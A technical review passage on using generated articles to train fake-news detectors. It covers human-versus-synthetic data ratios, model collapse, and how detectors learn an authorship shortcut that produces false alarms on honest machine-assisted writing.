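Ashok and May (2024), in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, gradually replaced human data with generated data. They used four datasets for fact verification, where a model decides whether evidence supports a claim, and four for answering questions about a text. They gave GPT-3.5 the same evidence texts that the human annotators had used and had it write new claims with labels or new questions with answers. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on mixtures of human and generated data, keeping the total number of examples constant, and tested it only on human-written examples.

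Replacing up to 90% of the human examples with generated ones lowered scores only slightly. Replacing the last 10% often lowered them more than replacing the first 90%. Ashok and May looked more closely at the last 10% with training sets of 5,000 examples. On every dataset, models trained on 97.5% generated data did better than models trained on generated data alone. The 97.5% sets included 125 human examples, or 12 or 13 for SciFact, which had only 500 training examples.

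The pattern held when the researchers generated examples with GPT-4, trained Mistral 7B instead of Llama, or had the generator reason step by step. It also held for most datasets with only 1,000 training examples, though the results were noisier.

Ashok and May also estimated how many generated examples it takes to match 200 human ones. For each dataset, they fitted a curve to the scores of models trained only on generated data:

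score = a₀ + a₁ × ln(number of generated examples)

They then added 200 human examples to a generated set, measured the new score, and used the curve to find how many generated examples would give the same score. For example, on an invented curve with a₀ = 50 and a₁ = 3, training on 3,000 generated examples gives a score of 74.0. If adding 200 human examples raises it to 76.1, matching that score with generated examples alone would take e^((76.1 − 50)/3), or about 6,000, so the 200 human examples help as much as 3,000 more generated ones.

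On WANLI, one of the fact-verification datasets, 200 human examples were worth more than 17,000 generated ones, or about 85 generated examples for each human one. Human labelling is therefore better value if a human example costs less than about 85 generated ones. (The paper gives a ratio of 73 and states it the wrong way round.) On FEVER, whose claims come from altered Wikipedia sentences, 200 human examples were worth at least 2,000 generated ones.

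A small change in score can change these estimates greatly because the calculation uses an exponential. In the invented example, a score one point higher would raise the value of the 200 human examples from 3,000 generated examples to about 5,400. This effect is larger when the curve is flatter. For FairyTaleQA, a set of questions about children's stories, the estimate was over 200,000, which Ashok and May sensibly do not take literally.

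There are good reasons to expect a similar result in news detection. A few human-written fakes could show a detector what real forgers do and correct what it learned from the generator's tendencies. Ashok and May found that generated examples reused more of the evidence's wording than human-written ones did. Without explicit instructions about labels, GPT-3.5 wrote true claims 90% of the time, whereas true claims made up 33% to 60% of the original datasets. A news generator could have similar tendencies.

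A fact-verification model receives evidence along with each claim, unlike a fake-news detector. Even in the fully generated training sets, the evidence came from the original datasets. GPT-3.5 also wrote both the true and the false claims, so a model couldn't use authorship to predict the label. If a builder generates only fakes, the detector can learn to label text as fake because a language model wrote it, and including a few human-written fakes may not be enough to prevent this.

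The human training examples also came from the same datasets as the test examples, so some of the benefit of those 125 examples may come from learning how one group of annotators phrased claims, which wouldn't help with text from elsewhere. Ashok and May acknowledge this. All their data was in English. *Beyond Translation* (2025) reports that adding generated data improved fact-checking across several languages, but that task also includes evidence.

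### Model collapse

A common worry about training on generated text is *model collapse*, which Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) demonstrated in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, used it to generate a new dataset, fine-tuned the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. Rare content disappeared first, and later models produced repetitive or nonsensical text. The decline was much smaller when each round kept 10% of the original data.

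Rare content disappears first because a sample of generated articles can miss it by chance. Suppose one article in 1,000 covers a particular kind of hoax, and a model learns this frequency perfectly, then writes 1,000 new articles. The chance that none of them covers the hoax is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If that happens and the next model trains only on the new articles, neither it nor its successors will have examples of the hoax to learn from. Keeping the original articles in the training data prevents this, however many rounds follow.

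Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, calculated how error grows over repeated rounds of training on generated data for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data. If each round's data replaces the last, the error grows by the same amount every round. If the data accumulates, round k adds only 1/k² as much error as the first round, so the total never exceeds 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, or about 1.64, times the first round's error. In their experiments, language models also deteriorated when new data replaced old data, but not when the data accumulated.

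Training a fake-news detector on generated articles usually involves a single round, since no later generator learns from the detector's labels. The training set may still lack rare kinds of fake news because the generator seldom writes them, but this loss doesn't compound. Ashok and May found that models trained only on generated examples still did reasonably well, and suggest that the varied human-written evidence texts reduced the risk of such loss.

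Scraping news can bring back the loop in which models train on generated text. A builder who scrapes this year's news as "human-written" seeds will collect some articles drafted by language models, because news agencies now use them to write drafts. If the builder fine-tunes a generator on those articles, publishes the output and scrapes again the next year, each round starts from the previous round's text. A similar loop forms when a detector labels new articles and its successor trains on those labels, including the wrong ones. Old collections such as GossipCop are useful despite their faults, because people wrote the articles before chatbots existed.

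### Choosing the share

Builders can't safely copy a published share of generated text and have to find the right amount for each dataset, generator and detector. In *Synthetic News Generation for Fake News Classification*, Sittar, Golob and Smiljanić generated examples by altering true COVID-19 articles. BERT did worse on ordinary news once these examples made up more than 10% of the training data. Chalehchaleh and colleagues got their best results with one generated fake per original.

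The builder of a detector should set aside human-written validation and test articles before generating anything, so that no rewrite of a test article enters the training set. The builder then trains the detector a few times with each of several amounts of generated text, including none, and picks the amount that does best on the validation set. The comparison should also include reweighting, duplicating and back-translating existing articles, each with its own best classification threshold. If generated articles don't do better than these methods, they aren't worth the work of checking their labels.

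Small validation sets make it hard to choose the right amount of generated text reliably. If a detector catches 60 of 100 validation fakes, its recall has a standard error of about five percentage points, which is larger than many of the gains in these studies. Testing more amounts makes it more likely that the best result is due to luck. A builder with only a few hundred human-written fakes may do better to compare just two or three amounts and spend any spare money on labelling more fakes for validation.

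## Tests across human and machine writing: do detectors learn falsehood or authorship?

Choosing the right amount of generated text doesn't help if the detector learns the wrong thing from it. Suppose a builder trains a detector on 1,000 real articles by journalists and 1,000 fakes by a language model. A program that recognises machine writing, and knows nothing about truth, would label all 2,000 correctly. It would also get a perfect score on held-out articles from the same collection. The four-way split shows where it fails:

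| Test articles | Flagged as fake | Labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Human real | 0% | 100% |
| Human fake | 0% | 0% |
| Machine real | 100% | 0% |
| Machine fake | 100% | 100% |

The program's accuracy is 50%, no better than guessing, when the data has equal numbers of all four kinds. It could still match the AUC above 0.99 that Aperstein and colleagues reported on generated clickbait, because their data had only two of the four kinds.

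Real detectors usually learn a mixture of cues. One way to see how much they have learned about truth is to compare only articles with the same kind of author:

separation = share of fakes flagged − share of real articles flagged

If a detector flags 90% of machine-written fake news but also 70% of machine-written real news, the gap between the two rates is only 20 points. A perfect detector would have a gap of 100 points, and one that detected only authorship would have a gap of 0.

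### Detectors trained with ChatGPT's fakes

Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, using two datasets they built from FakeNewsNet. For each human-written fake, they gave ChatGPT the headline and a short description and had it write a new article. This produced 4,084 machine-written fakes for the celebrity news dataset, GossipCop++, and 97 for the political one, PolitiFact++. The generated fakes had a MAUVE score of about 72% against the human-written ones, compared with 1% to 3% for fakes that ChatGPT wrote without such a seed.

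The researchers then trained ten detectors on real articles written by humans and fake articles written by humans and by machines. The detectors were the base and large versions of BERT, RoBERTa, ELECTRA, ALBERT and DeBERTa, all encoders. On GossipCop++ they caught 98% to 100% of the machine-written fakes but only 56% to 78% of the human-written ones. Detectors can evidently distinguish two kinds of text even when their MAUVE score is high.

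On PolitiFact++, the detectors caught at least 99% of the machine-written fakes but 30% to 68% of the human-written ones. These scores are all multiples of 1/97, so the test set included every fake in PolitiFact++. The detectors must have trained on other articles, presumably those in GossipCop++.

To check whether machine-written fakes are just more obviously false, Su and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase real articles and tested the same detectors on the results. On GossipCop++, the detectors recognised 80% to 93% of the human-written real articles as real, but only 24% to 58% of the paraphrases.

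This conclusion depends on the paraphrases still being true. Two of the researchers rated the original and paraphrased versions of 100 pairs from each dataset, scoring them from 0 to 5 for readability, apparent authenticity and journalistic style. Average scores for originals and paraphrases differed by 0.1, and the two raters agreed closely (kappa of 0.85 to 0.88). Similarity in meaning, measured with an embedding model, was 0.95. None of these scores measures whether individual facts are correct, and the raters were judging their own data. Still, factual errors would have to be extremely common to explain why the large version of RoBERTa flagged three quarters of the paraphrases.

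### Adding machine-written real news

The remedy was to add machine-paraphrased real news to the training data, so that machine writing appeared under both the "real" and "fake" labels. The table shows the percentage of GossipCop++ articles that the large detectors labelled correctly.

| Detector | Human fake, before | Human fake, after | Machine real, before | Machine real, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
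| RoBERTa | 78.0 | 84.5 | 24.2 | 90.7 |
| BERT | 70.1 | 77.9 | 52.6 | 89.5 |
| ELECTRA | 71.7 | 77.6 | 32.0 | 90.8 |
| ALBERT | 56.4 | 62.4 | 58.0 | 93.5 |
| DeBERTa | 67.6 | 77.4 | 38.4 | 94.1 |

On PolitiFact++, the ten detectors' accuracy on paraphrased real news rose from 26–60% to 88–97%. Nine of them also caught more human-written fakes, and the tenth missed three more than before.

The comparison leaves out human-written real news, which is most of what honest newsrooms have published. A detector that became more likely to label human writing as fake would catch more human-written fakes, but it would also mislabel more real news written by people.

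Su and colleagues also tried removing clues to authorship instead of adding data. They trained a simple classifier on features such as punctuation and word length, then dropped the features that differed between human and machine fakes. Accuracy on human-written fakes rose from 47% to 54%, but on human-written real news it fell from 77% to 72%, and overall accuracy fell from 74% to 71%. Some of the dropped features had also helped to separate real news from fake.

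### How the training mix changes each result

The follow-up, *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models*, uses the same datasets and types of detector, and reports accuracy for all four kinds of article. The table shows the large RoBERTa's accuracy on GossipCop++, with one row for each training set. "Half" means half human-written and half machine-written.

| Real training articles | Fake training articles | Human real | Human fake | Machine real | Machine fake |
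|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 83.7 | 77.9 | 79.9 | 85.4 |
| Human | One third machine | 77.3 | 80.4 | 21.5 | 99.6 |
| Human | Half | 80.7 | 75.4 | 19.5 | 99.8 |
| Human | Machine | 97.6 | 12.1 | 19.8 | 99.8 |
| Half | Human | 75.9 | 79.9 | 97.2 | 20.4 |
| Half | Half | 66.6 | 84.0 | 86.8 | 99.3 |
| Machine | Human | 29.0 | 92.2 | 94.7 | 4.4 |
| Machine | Machine | 85.4 | 43.7 | 85.7 | 99.5 |

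When trained on human-written real articles and machine-written fakes, RoBERTa came close to judging by authorship alone. It flagged 80% of machine-paraphrased real news and caught only 12% of human-written fakes. The other nine detectors flagged 54% to 80% of the paraphrases and caught 1% to 19% of the human-written fakes. RoBERTa had still learned something besides authorship, because it flagged machine-written fakes about 20 points more often than machine-paraphrased real news.

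The bias reverses when detectors train on machine-written real news and human-written fakes. RoBERTa trained this way labels 71% of real human-written articles as fake and misses nearly all the machine-written fakes. Detectors therefore learn whichever link between author and label the training data contains, rather than a fixed bias against machine writing.

Even when machine-written articles made up only a third of the fakes and none of the real news, false alarms on paraphrased real news rose from 16% to 60%, averaged over the ten detectors. The multilingual experiments of Chalehchaleh and colleagues may have the same problem, because in their best training mixture half of the fakes and none of the real news were machine-written. The size of the effect may differ, since they used different data and a different generator, but an F1 score on human-written news wouldn't reveal it.

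### Why the two studies give different advice

*Fake News Detectors are Biased* recommends adding machine-written real news to the training data. *Adapting Fake News Detection* recommends training only on human-written news if the detector will be used on the kind of news it was trained on, or if nobody knows how much of its input will be machine-written. If the training data does include machine-written news, the share should be lower than in the news the detector will classify.

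The difference comes mainly from the starting point. The earlier study started with training data that already contained ChatGPT's fakes and looked for a way to offset them, while the follow-up also tested training without any machine text. RoBERTa trained only on human articles had a separation of 62 points on human text and 65 on machine text, so it handled ChatGPT's articles without having been trained on any.

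The follow-up also measured a drawback that the earlier study left out. When paraphrases replaced half of the human-written real news in a training set whose fakes were half machine-written, average accuracy across the ten detectors rose from 37% to 90% on machine-written real news and from 64% to 72% on human-written fakes. The drawback was that average accuracy on human-written real news fell from 85% to 75%, with a drop for every detector.

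Some of the improvement on human-written fakes in *Fake News Detectors are Biased* probably comes from a change in how many of the human-written training articles are fake. With equal class sizes, the replacement raises that share from a third to half, so a detector that can recognise human writing will become more likely to label it fake.

Compared with training on human articles alone, training on the balanced mixture raised average accuracy on machine-written fakes from 75% to 96%, and on machine-written real news from 84% to 90%. However, it lowered accuracy on human-written real news from 84% to 75%. The balanced mixture therefore suits a detector used on a site full of generated text, but not one used on an archive of old newspapers.

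Neither study quite tests augmentation. Su and colleagues kept the classes balanced, so generated fakes seem to have replaced human-written ones instead of adding to them. A builder with only 100 human-written fakes can't get the same results by leaving generated ones out. Su and colleagues also describe the training and test split only for human-written articles. If they split the rewrites without regard to the articles they were based on, many test rewrites would retell stories from the training set, which would make the human-trained detectors look better than they are on new stories.

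### Celebrity news to politics

Su and colleagues give different advice for detectors that will be used on another subject. They recommend adding some machine-written news, both real and fake, to the training data, because the drop in accuracy from GossipCop++ to PolitiFact++ was mostly smaller for detectors trained on the balanced mixture. RoBERTa's accuracy on human-written fakes fell by 6 points after training on that mixture, compared with 16 after training on human articles alone.

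A smaller drop doesn't always mean a better detector, because the mixture had already lowered accuracy on celebrity news. The table gives averages across the five large detectors on the political articles.

| Training articles | Human-written politics | Machine-written politics |
|---|---|---|
| All human | 55.6% | 73.8% |
| Balanced mixture | 54.5% | 93.4% |

Each figure is the average of accuracy on real and fake news, so guessing would score 50%. Training on the mixture greatly improved scores on machine-written political news but didn't improve them on human-written political news. After this training, all five detectors wrongly flagged more real human-written political articles as fake, though ALBERT flagged only one more. RoBERTa flagged 78% of them, up from 69%. Small differences are unreliable with only 97 fake and 194 real human-written articles, but there is no sign that training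 on generated celebrity news helped the detectors recognize falsehood in general.

### Shortcuts within machine writing

If every training article is machine-written, a detector can't use authorship to predict the label. RoBERTa trained this way correctly labelled 86% of machine-written real news and 99.5% of machine-written fakes, but only 44% of human-written fakes. ChatGPT wrote the real news by paraphrasing whole articles and the fakes from a headline and a description, so RoBERTa may have learned to tell paraphrase from free composition rather than real from fake. Su and colleagues found that the two kinds of machine text differed more in length than human-written real and fake news did.

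The same problem affects Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Linguistic Fingerprints for LLM-Generated Fake News Detection*. Their detector, LIFE, works in four steps:

1. A BERT classifier removes one sentence at a time from an article and measures how far its verdict changes. The ten sentences with the largest effect go to the next step.
2. Llama 2, instructed to reconstruct the text as fake news, reads these sentences.
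3. For each word or part of a word, the program records the probability that Llama 2 gave it.
4. A small neural network classifies the resulting list of probabilities as real or fake.

Words in fake articles tended to get higher probabilities than words in real ones. Wang and colleagues call this difference a linguistic fingerprint of the malicious prompt used to generate the fakes. LIFE's accuracy on the machine-written part of GossipCop++ was 0.937, compared with 0.908 for SheepDog and 0.897 for RoBERTa.

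This is a fairer test than comparing human-written real news with machine-written fakes, because ChatGPT wrote both classes. But a model composing freely from a headline tends to choose predictable words, while a paraphrase keeps names and details from its source. That could produce the same fingerprint whether or not the article was true. A better test would have a model compose true articles from true summaries and paraphrase complete fake articles. The researchers repeated the experiment with three other generators, and LIFE scored 0.916 to 0.948, but they built those datasets by the same procedure.

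LIFE also has a reported accuracy of 0.890 and F1 of 0.926 on a dataset that mixes human and machine writing. These scores are inconsistent with the dataset. By the formula for F1, correctly labelled articles of one class would have to make up 69% of the test set, but the dataset is almost evenly split, with 375 fake and 400 real articles. It's therefore hard to judge how well LIFE handles mixed authorship.

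Das and Dodge had each model paraphrase both real and fake items, so the two groups didn't differ in whether the model had composed or paraphrased them. They tested 17 detectors, from decision trees to a fine-tuned Llama, on COVID-19 news. Every detector did worse on the paraphrases. The table shows accuracy for three detectors and the average over all 17.

| Detector | Human-written | GPT paraphrases | Llama paraphrases | Pegasus paraphrases |
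|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.930 | 0.922 | 0.902 | 0.877 |
| Llama | 0.939 | 0.918 | 0.927 | 0.879 |
| Decision tree, word counts | 0.856 | 0.807 | 0.793 | 0.804 |
| Average of all 17 | 0.894 | 0.874 | 0.863 | 0.842 |

An average drop of two to five points is much smaller than the collapse on paraphrased real news in the ChatGPT experiments. This fits the finding that detectors trained on human-written news transfer fairly well to machine text. Das and Dodge interpret the drop as evidence that paraphrasing helps fake news escape detection, but their scores combine both classes, so some of the drop could come from false alarms on real news. Pegasus, an older paraphrasing model, also preserved meaning less well than GPT, and some of its rewrites may no longer have matched their labels. On LIAR, which uses labels for six degrees of truth, most accuracies were between 0.20 and 0.28, and paraphrasing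 had no consistent effect.

Newer test sets can reward the authorship shortcut too. In *Many Ways to Be Fake*, Wang, Koneru and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to create 6,798 fake articles, many of which mix true and false statements. They found that even advanced models that reason before answering struggle with these mixtures. But because the set contains only machine-written fakes, a program that flagged all machine writing would get every article right. Anyone using the set therefore needs to add true articles written by the same two models.

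The label on a generated article can be wrong. When the researchers reviewed a sample of 480 articles, they found 17 that corrected the false statement they were supposed to spread, and another 18 with claims that the reviewers could neither confirm nor refute. The researchers filtered out articles that corrected the false statement.

### Headline classifiers on generated headlines

Classifiers trained on human writing don't always transfer well. In a master's thesis at Lakehead University, *Large-scale news headline quality analysis*, McCutcheon (2026) trained classifiers on 57.5 million headlines and links from news websites. Each headline was labelled "high quality" or "low quality" based on expert ratings of its website. DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, was 90.3% accurate, and a set of 25 decision trees using measured language features was 88.1% accurate.

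McCutcheon then had 14 small language models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, write 2,000 invented headlines each. Half of the prompts asked for over-the-top headlines, labeled low quality, and half for believable ones, labeled high quality. Accuracy fell to between 54% and 63% for DistilBERT and between 35% and 48% for the decision trees. These ranges exclude two Gemma models that kept repeating the same headlines, on which DistilBERT scored 78% and 89%.

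Both classifiers labelled most of the generated headlines low quality. DistilBERT gave that label to 74% of them overall, including 86% of the over-the-top headlines and 62% of the believable ones. The thesis's error table for the decision trees implies an accuracy of 55%, but the trees scored below 50% on each of the 14 models. Swapping the table's two rows gives 45%, which is consistent with those scores. If the rows were swapped by mistake, the trees rated 25% of the over-the-top headlines high quality, compared with 14% of the believable ones.

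The experiment can't establish that the classifiers are biased against machine writing, although the results look that way. All the generated headlines were false, even those labelled "high quality", so the classifiers were not misjudging honest news. The labels also changed meaning, from the reputation of a website in training to the wording of a prompt in testing. McCutcheon shows that 90% accuracy on human-written headlines doesn't guarantee a useful score on generated ones. Measuring bias would require testing the classifiers on true headlines that a model had rewritten.

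### Human-written data has shortcuts too

A detector trained only on human writing may still not learn to tell true from false. In the corpus that Verma audited, people wrote both the real and the fake news, but all the real news came from Reuters. The strongest predictors of "real" included "said" and the names of weekdays, which are common in agency reports. Predictors of "fake" included "video" and "getty", from the picture credits on websites.

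Deleting such words barely helped. Removing the 1,000 most influential single words lowered a simple classifier's F1 only from 0.981 to 0.926. The shortcut was spread across the whole style of writing. The classifier also needed little data to find it, reaching an F1 of 0.933 with 543 training articles.

Verma then trained the detectors on some subject categories and tested them on others. DistilBERT's F1 on fakes fell from 0.999 to 0.259, because it labelled almost everything fake. The simpler model Verma had selected fell only from 0.991 to 0.807. Part of both drops came from the smaller share of fakes in the new test set, but DistilBERT still did worse after a correction for that. DistilBERT was the more capable detector, and it had learned the shortcut more thoroughly. Validation didn't reveal the problem, because it used articles from the training subjects, on which DistilBERT's F1 was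 0.9995.

Testing on later articles didn't expose the problem either, since the outlets' house styles hadn't changed. The corpus has no fake articles in Reuters style and no true ones from the flagged outlets, so a detector couldn't learn from it to tell style from truth.

Builders can also accidentally add a shortcut when they prepare the text. Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026), in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, examined collections of scientific writing in which human texts kept the line breaks from the original PDFs while generated texts were single blocks. Changing only the line breaks in machine-written abstracts reversed 20% to 27% of one public detector's correct decisions. The same could happen to a fake-news detector if its real training articles come from web pages and its fake ones come directly from a chatbot.

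### Checks before relying on a detector

The builder should first count the training articles in each part of the four-way split. If generated articles appear under only one label, the builder should expect the detector to use authorship as a shortcut. Adding generated articles to the other label helps only if the model wrote both kinds in the same way. A builder who paraphrases fakes should also paraphrase real news with the same model and similar instructions, and the two sets should have similar lengths and formatting. A quick test is to train a classifier on length, punctuation and line breaks alone. If it does well, the main detector can probably use those clues too.

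The test set then needs all four kinds of article, with a separate score for each, because an average can hide a serious failure. On GossipCop++, training RoBERTa on the balanced mixture instead of only human-written articles raised its average score over the four kinds from 82% to 84%, but it also raised the false alarm rate on real human-written news from 16% to 33%. Human-written real and fake news matters most for a detector that will mainly be used on human writing, and it should come from outlets and subjects that weren't in the training data.

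Machine-written test articles should include some from a generator that wasn't used to produce the training data, as in AdStyle's test with Gemini-Pro. This shows whether the detector depends on one model's writing patterns. The test doesn't rule out a general bias against machine writing, which would also affect how the detector classifies the new generator's accurate articles.

The builder can measure that bias directly by taking real articles that the detector correctly passes, having a model edit them, checking that the facts are unchanged and running the detector again. Any new false alarm must come from the editing. With 200 articles and a false-alarm rate of 10%, the standard error is about two percentage points, which is precise enough to detect failures like those in the ChatGPT experiments. The builder should test light corrections and translations as well as full paraphrases, because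 nobody knows whether results for one apply to the others.

False alarms can also depend on the subject. In *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, Lai (2026) asked four recent language models to judge whether real GossipCop articles were true. The false-alarm rate was higher for entertainment news than for hard news by 10.1 percentage points with DeepSeek-V3.2 and by 8.8 with GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash showed no comparable difference. Rewriting the entertainment stories in a hard-news style changed little, so a detector that ignores tone can still be biased against a genre.

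### Honest writers who use models

Some builders might accept the authorship shortcut on the grounds that machine writing is a sign of fake news. That argument had some basis. Su and colleagues cite an estimate that synthetic articles increased by 342% on misinformation sites and by 79% on mainstream ones between January 2022 and April 2023.

The usefulness of machine authorship as a sign of fake news depends on how many honest writers use models. Suppose one article in ten is fake, and models write 60% of the fakes and 5% of the real articles. Of 1,000 articles, models write 60 fakes and 45 real ones, so a machine-written article is fake 57% of the time. If newsrooms then use models for 30% of their real articles, the number of machine-written real articles rises to 270 and the figure falls to 18%. That is still above the 10% rate for all articles, but treating machine authorship as proof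 that an article is fake would be wrong more than four times in five.

The false alarms mainly affect people who use models honestly. If a newspaper had 1,000 true articles and a model had paraphrased 300 of them, the RoBERTa detector trained on human-written real news and machine-written fakes would wrongly flag about 240 of the 300 paraphrased articles and about 17 of the other 700, given its error rates. Correcting a writer's grammar changes much less text than paraphrasing, so it may cause fewer false alarms, but the ChatGPT experiments didn't test it.

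*CrisisFake* (2026), which studies posts about disasters, points out that a genuine victim may use a language model to translate a message or correct its grammar. A platform that rejects machine-written posts could suppress that person's report, while a false rumour typed by hand would get through.

*A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) describes a tool that shows users how likely a text is to be machine-written, as one signal of credibility. Its developers want to exclude machine translation and grammar correction and focus on text written for malicious purposes. But a classifier that uses only the words can't distinguish between identical paragraphs written for different purposes.

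Separating light editing from full generation is more realistic. *SnapJudge* (2026) presents a detector for scientific writing that classified 90% to 100% of model-written peer reviews as AI-generated, but at most 3% of human reviews that a model had polished. Its public demonstration counts polished text as human. In published scientific papers, however, passages flagged as possible AI use resembled generated text more than the polished examples did, so the boundary may be less clear in practice. Even a perfect version would show only whether a person or a model wrote a text, not whether the text is true.

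Readers' impressions aren't a good safeguard either. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), participants recognised 58.6% of fake machine-written texts as machine-written, but only 44.6% of truthful ones. Participants seem to associate machine writing with falsehood, as a badly trained detector does. An editor who thinks a flagged article "sounds like AI" may be repeating the detector's mistake.

*Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of detectors for Russian text, concludes that a "machine text" verdict can't justify an accusation against an author, partly because changing only the formatting can reverse it. Such a verdict is even weaker grounds for calling an article false, which requires checking the article's claims.
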